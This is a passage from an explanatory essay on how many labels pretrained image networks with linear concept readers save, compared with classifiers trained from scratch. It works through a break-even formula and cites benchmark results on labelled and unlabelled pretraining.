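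In forecasting, a formula with at most 513 weights had an average error of 0.551, close to the 0.538 of the best pretrained model, which had about 5 million weights. The formula predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, a method about a century old. Earlier automatic versions had done badly because they looked back only about five steps, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512.

When every method got only 20% of the labelled data, the models trained from scratch remained competitive. One pretrained model beat them in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics. Twenty per cent of a large dataset can still be many thousands of examples, so we can't infer from these results how the methods compare with 200 labels. Also, nearly all the pretrained models were fine-tuned rather than frozen.

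Pretraining had a much larger lead in the 2026 infrastructure benchmark, which also used satellite images, but the design of the network trained from scratch there was not chosen through a comparable search.

Tuning doesn't close the gap so easily on ordinary photographs. After the search over 100 combinations of settings, the network trained from scratch on 1,000 pictures of pets reached 48.0%, still far below the fine-tuned network's 90.4%. The pictures of trains are computer-generated and have little in common with photographs of pets, so it is hard to say which result they would resemble. Better tuning of the network trained from scratch might have reduced the readers' lead on the train pictures too, even though de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried 22 designs.

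### Counting the frozen network's own labels

A reader may need few labels only because the frozen network has already used many. If the frozen network cost N labels, and each of C concepts takes r labels with a reader or p with a classifier trained from pixels, readers need fewer labels in total when

N + C·r < C·p, or C > N/(p − r).

The three train networks each used N = 25,000 labels. In the worked crossover, the invented learning curves reach an error of 6% with r = 400 labels per concept for a reader and p = 2,500 for a classifier trained from scratch. Counting the network's own labels, the break-even point is 25,000/(2,500 − 400) ≈ 11.9 concepts, so readers save labels with 12 or more concepts. With 12, the totals are 29,800 labels with readers and 30,000 without.

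The formula depends on the difference between p and r, whereas the label ratio depends on their quotient. This can reverse the impression one gets from the ratio alone:

| Target error | Reader's labels per concept | Pixel classifier's labels per concept | Label ratio | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 900 | 12.3 | 31 |
| 6% | 400 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 12 |
| 5% | 900 | 3,600 | 4 | 10 |
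| 4% | 3,600 | 5,625 | 1.6 | 13 |

At 10% error, each reader needs a twelfth as many labels as a classifier trained from pixels, and it takes 31 concepts for the labels saved to match those used to train the frozen network. At 5% error, each reader needs a quarter as many labels as the classifier, but that saves more labels per concept (2,700), so ten concepts are enough.

If the network already exists or can be downloaded, nobody has to collect those N labels again, and readers save labels from the first concept. A network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labels would need about 610 concepts to break even at r = 400 and p = 2,500, but thousands of people can use the same network, and all their concepts count towards that total.

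The labels may also differ in price. If labelling whether a train is type A costs a tenth as much as labelling a concept, the 25,000 labels cost as much as 2,500 concept labels, and readers break even at the second concept. Concept labels can also be the cheaper kind, since labelling bird species takes someone who can tell 200 of them apart, while almost anyone can see whether a belly is yellow.

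The calculation assumes that someone without a frozen network would train a separate classifier for each concept. They could instead train one convolutional network to predict all 12 concepts, so that the concepts share its early layers. If this reduced p from 2,500 to 1,500 labels per concept, readers would break even only at the 23rd concept.

Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained network as the concept reader, so N appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If fine-tuning needs f labels per concept, the concept reader saves labels only when r is less than f, however many concepts there are.

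When there are many concepts, readers need less computation than separately fine-tuned networks. One pass through the frozen network gives activations for all the readers, while each fine-tuned network has to process every picture. This may justify accepting slightly lower accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Pretraining without labels

If pretraining uses no labels, N is zero and concept readers can save labels starting with the first concept, even if someone has to train the network specially. Nozawa and Sato note that researchers can enlarge an unlabelled collection at almost no cost, and that some have trained networks on a billion Instagram images. Nobody has to inspect each picture, though pictures and computing still cost money.

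Zhai and colleagues tested how far such networks can replace labelled pretraining. These are the average accuracies on their 19 tasks, again with 1,000 labels per task:

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Share of ImageNet labels used | Linear reader | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how far a picture has been rotated | None | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| BigBiGAN | None | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Recognising objects | 10% | 51.3% | 61.6% |
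| Recognising objects and rotations | 10% | 52.6% | 64.8% |
| Recognising objects | 100% | 57.1% | 65.6% |

BigBiGAN learns to generate pictures and to compress them into codes. Readers on BigBiGAN came within about two points of readers on the network trained with all 1.28 million labels. With fine-tuning, adding the rotation task to training on 10% of the labels closed 80% of the gap to training on all of them.

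The averages again hide large differences between tasks. For pet breeds, readers scored 42.1% on BigBiGAN and 87.7% on the network trained with all the labels. On the structured tasks, they scored 43.4% on BigBiGAN and 38.6% on the other network, perhaps because a network that generates pictures must represent where things are. A network pretrained without labels may therefore be better for reading positions, but using one to distinguish dog breeds may take more than 1,000 new labels to make up for those left out of pretraining.

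Choosing a network can also require labels. Nozawa and Sato point out that a lower loss during unlabelled pretraining doesn't reliably mean better accuracy on later tasks, so researchers usually compare networks by their accuracy on labelled tasks. If someone tries ten networks pretrained without labels and keeps the one with the best readers, the labels used for that comparison count towards the total.
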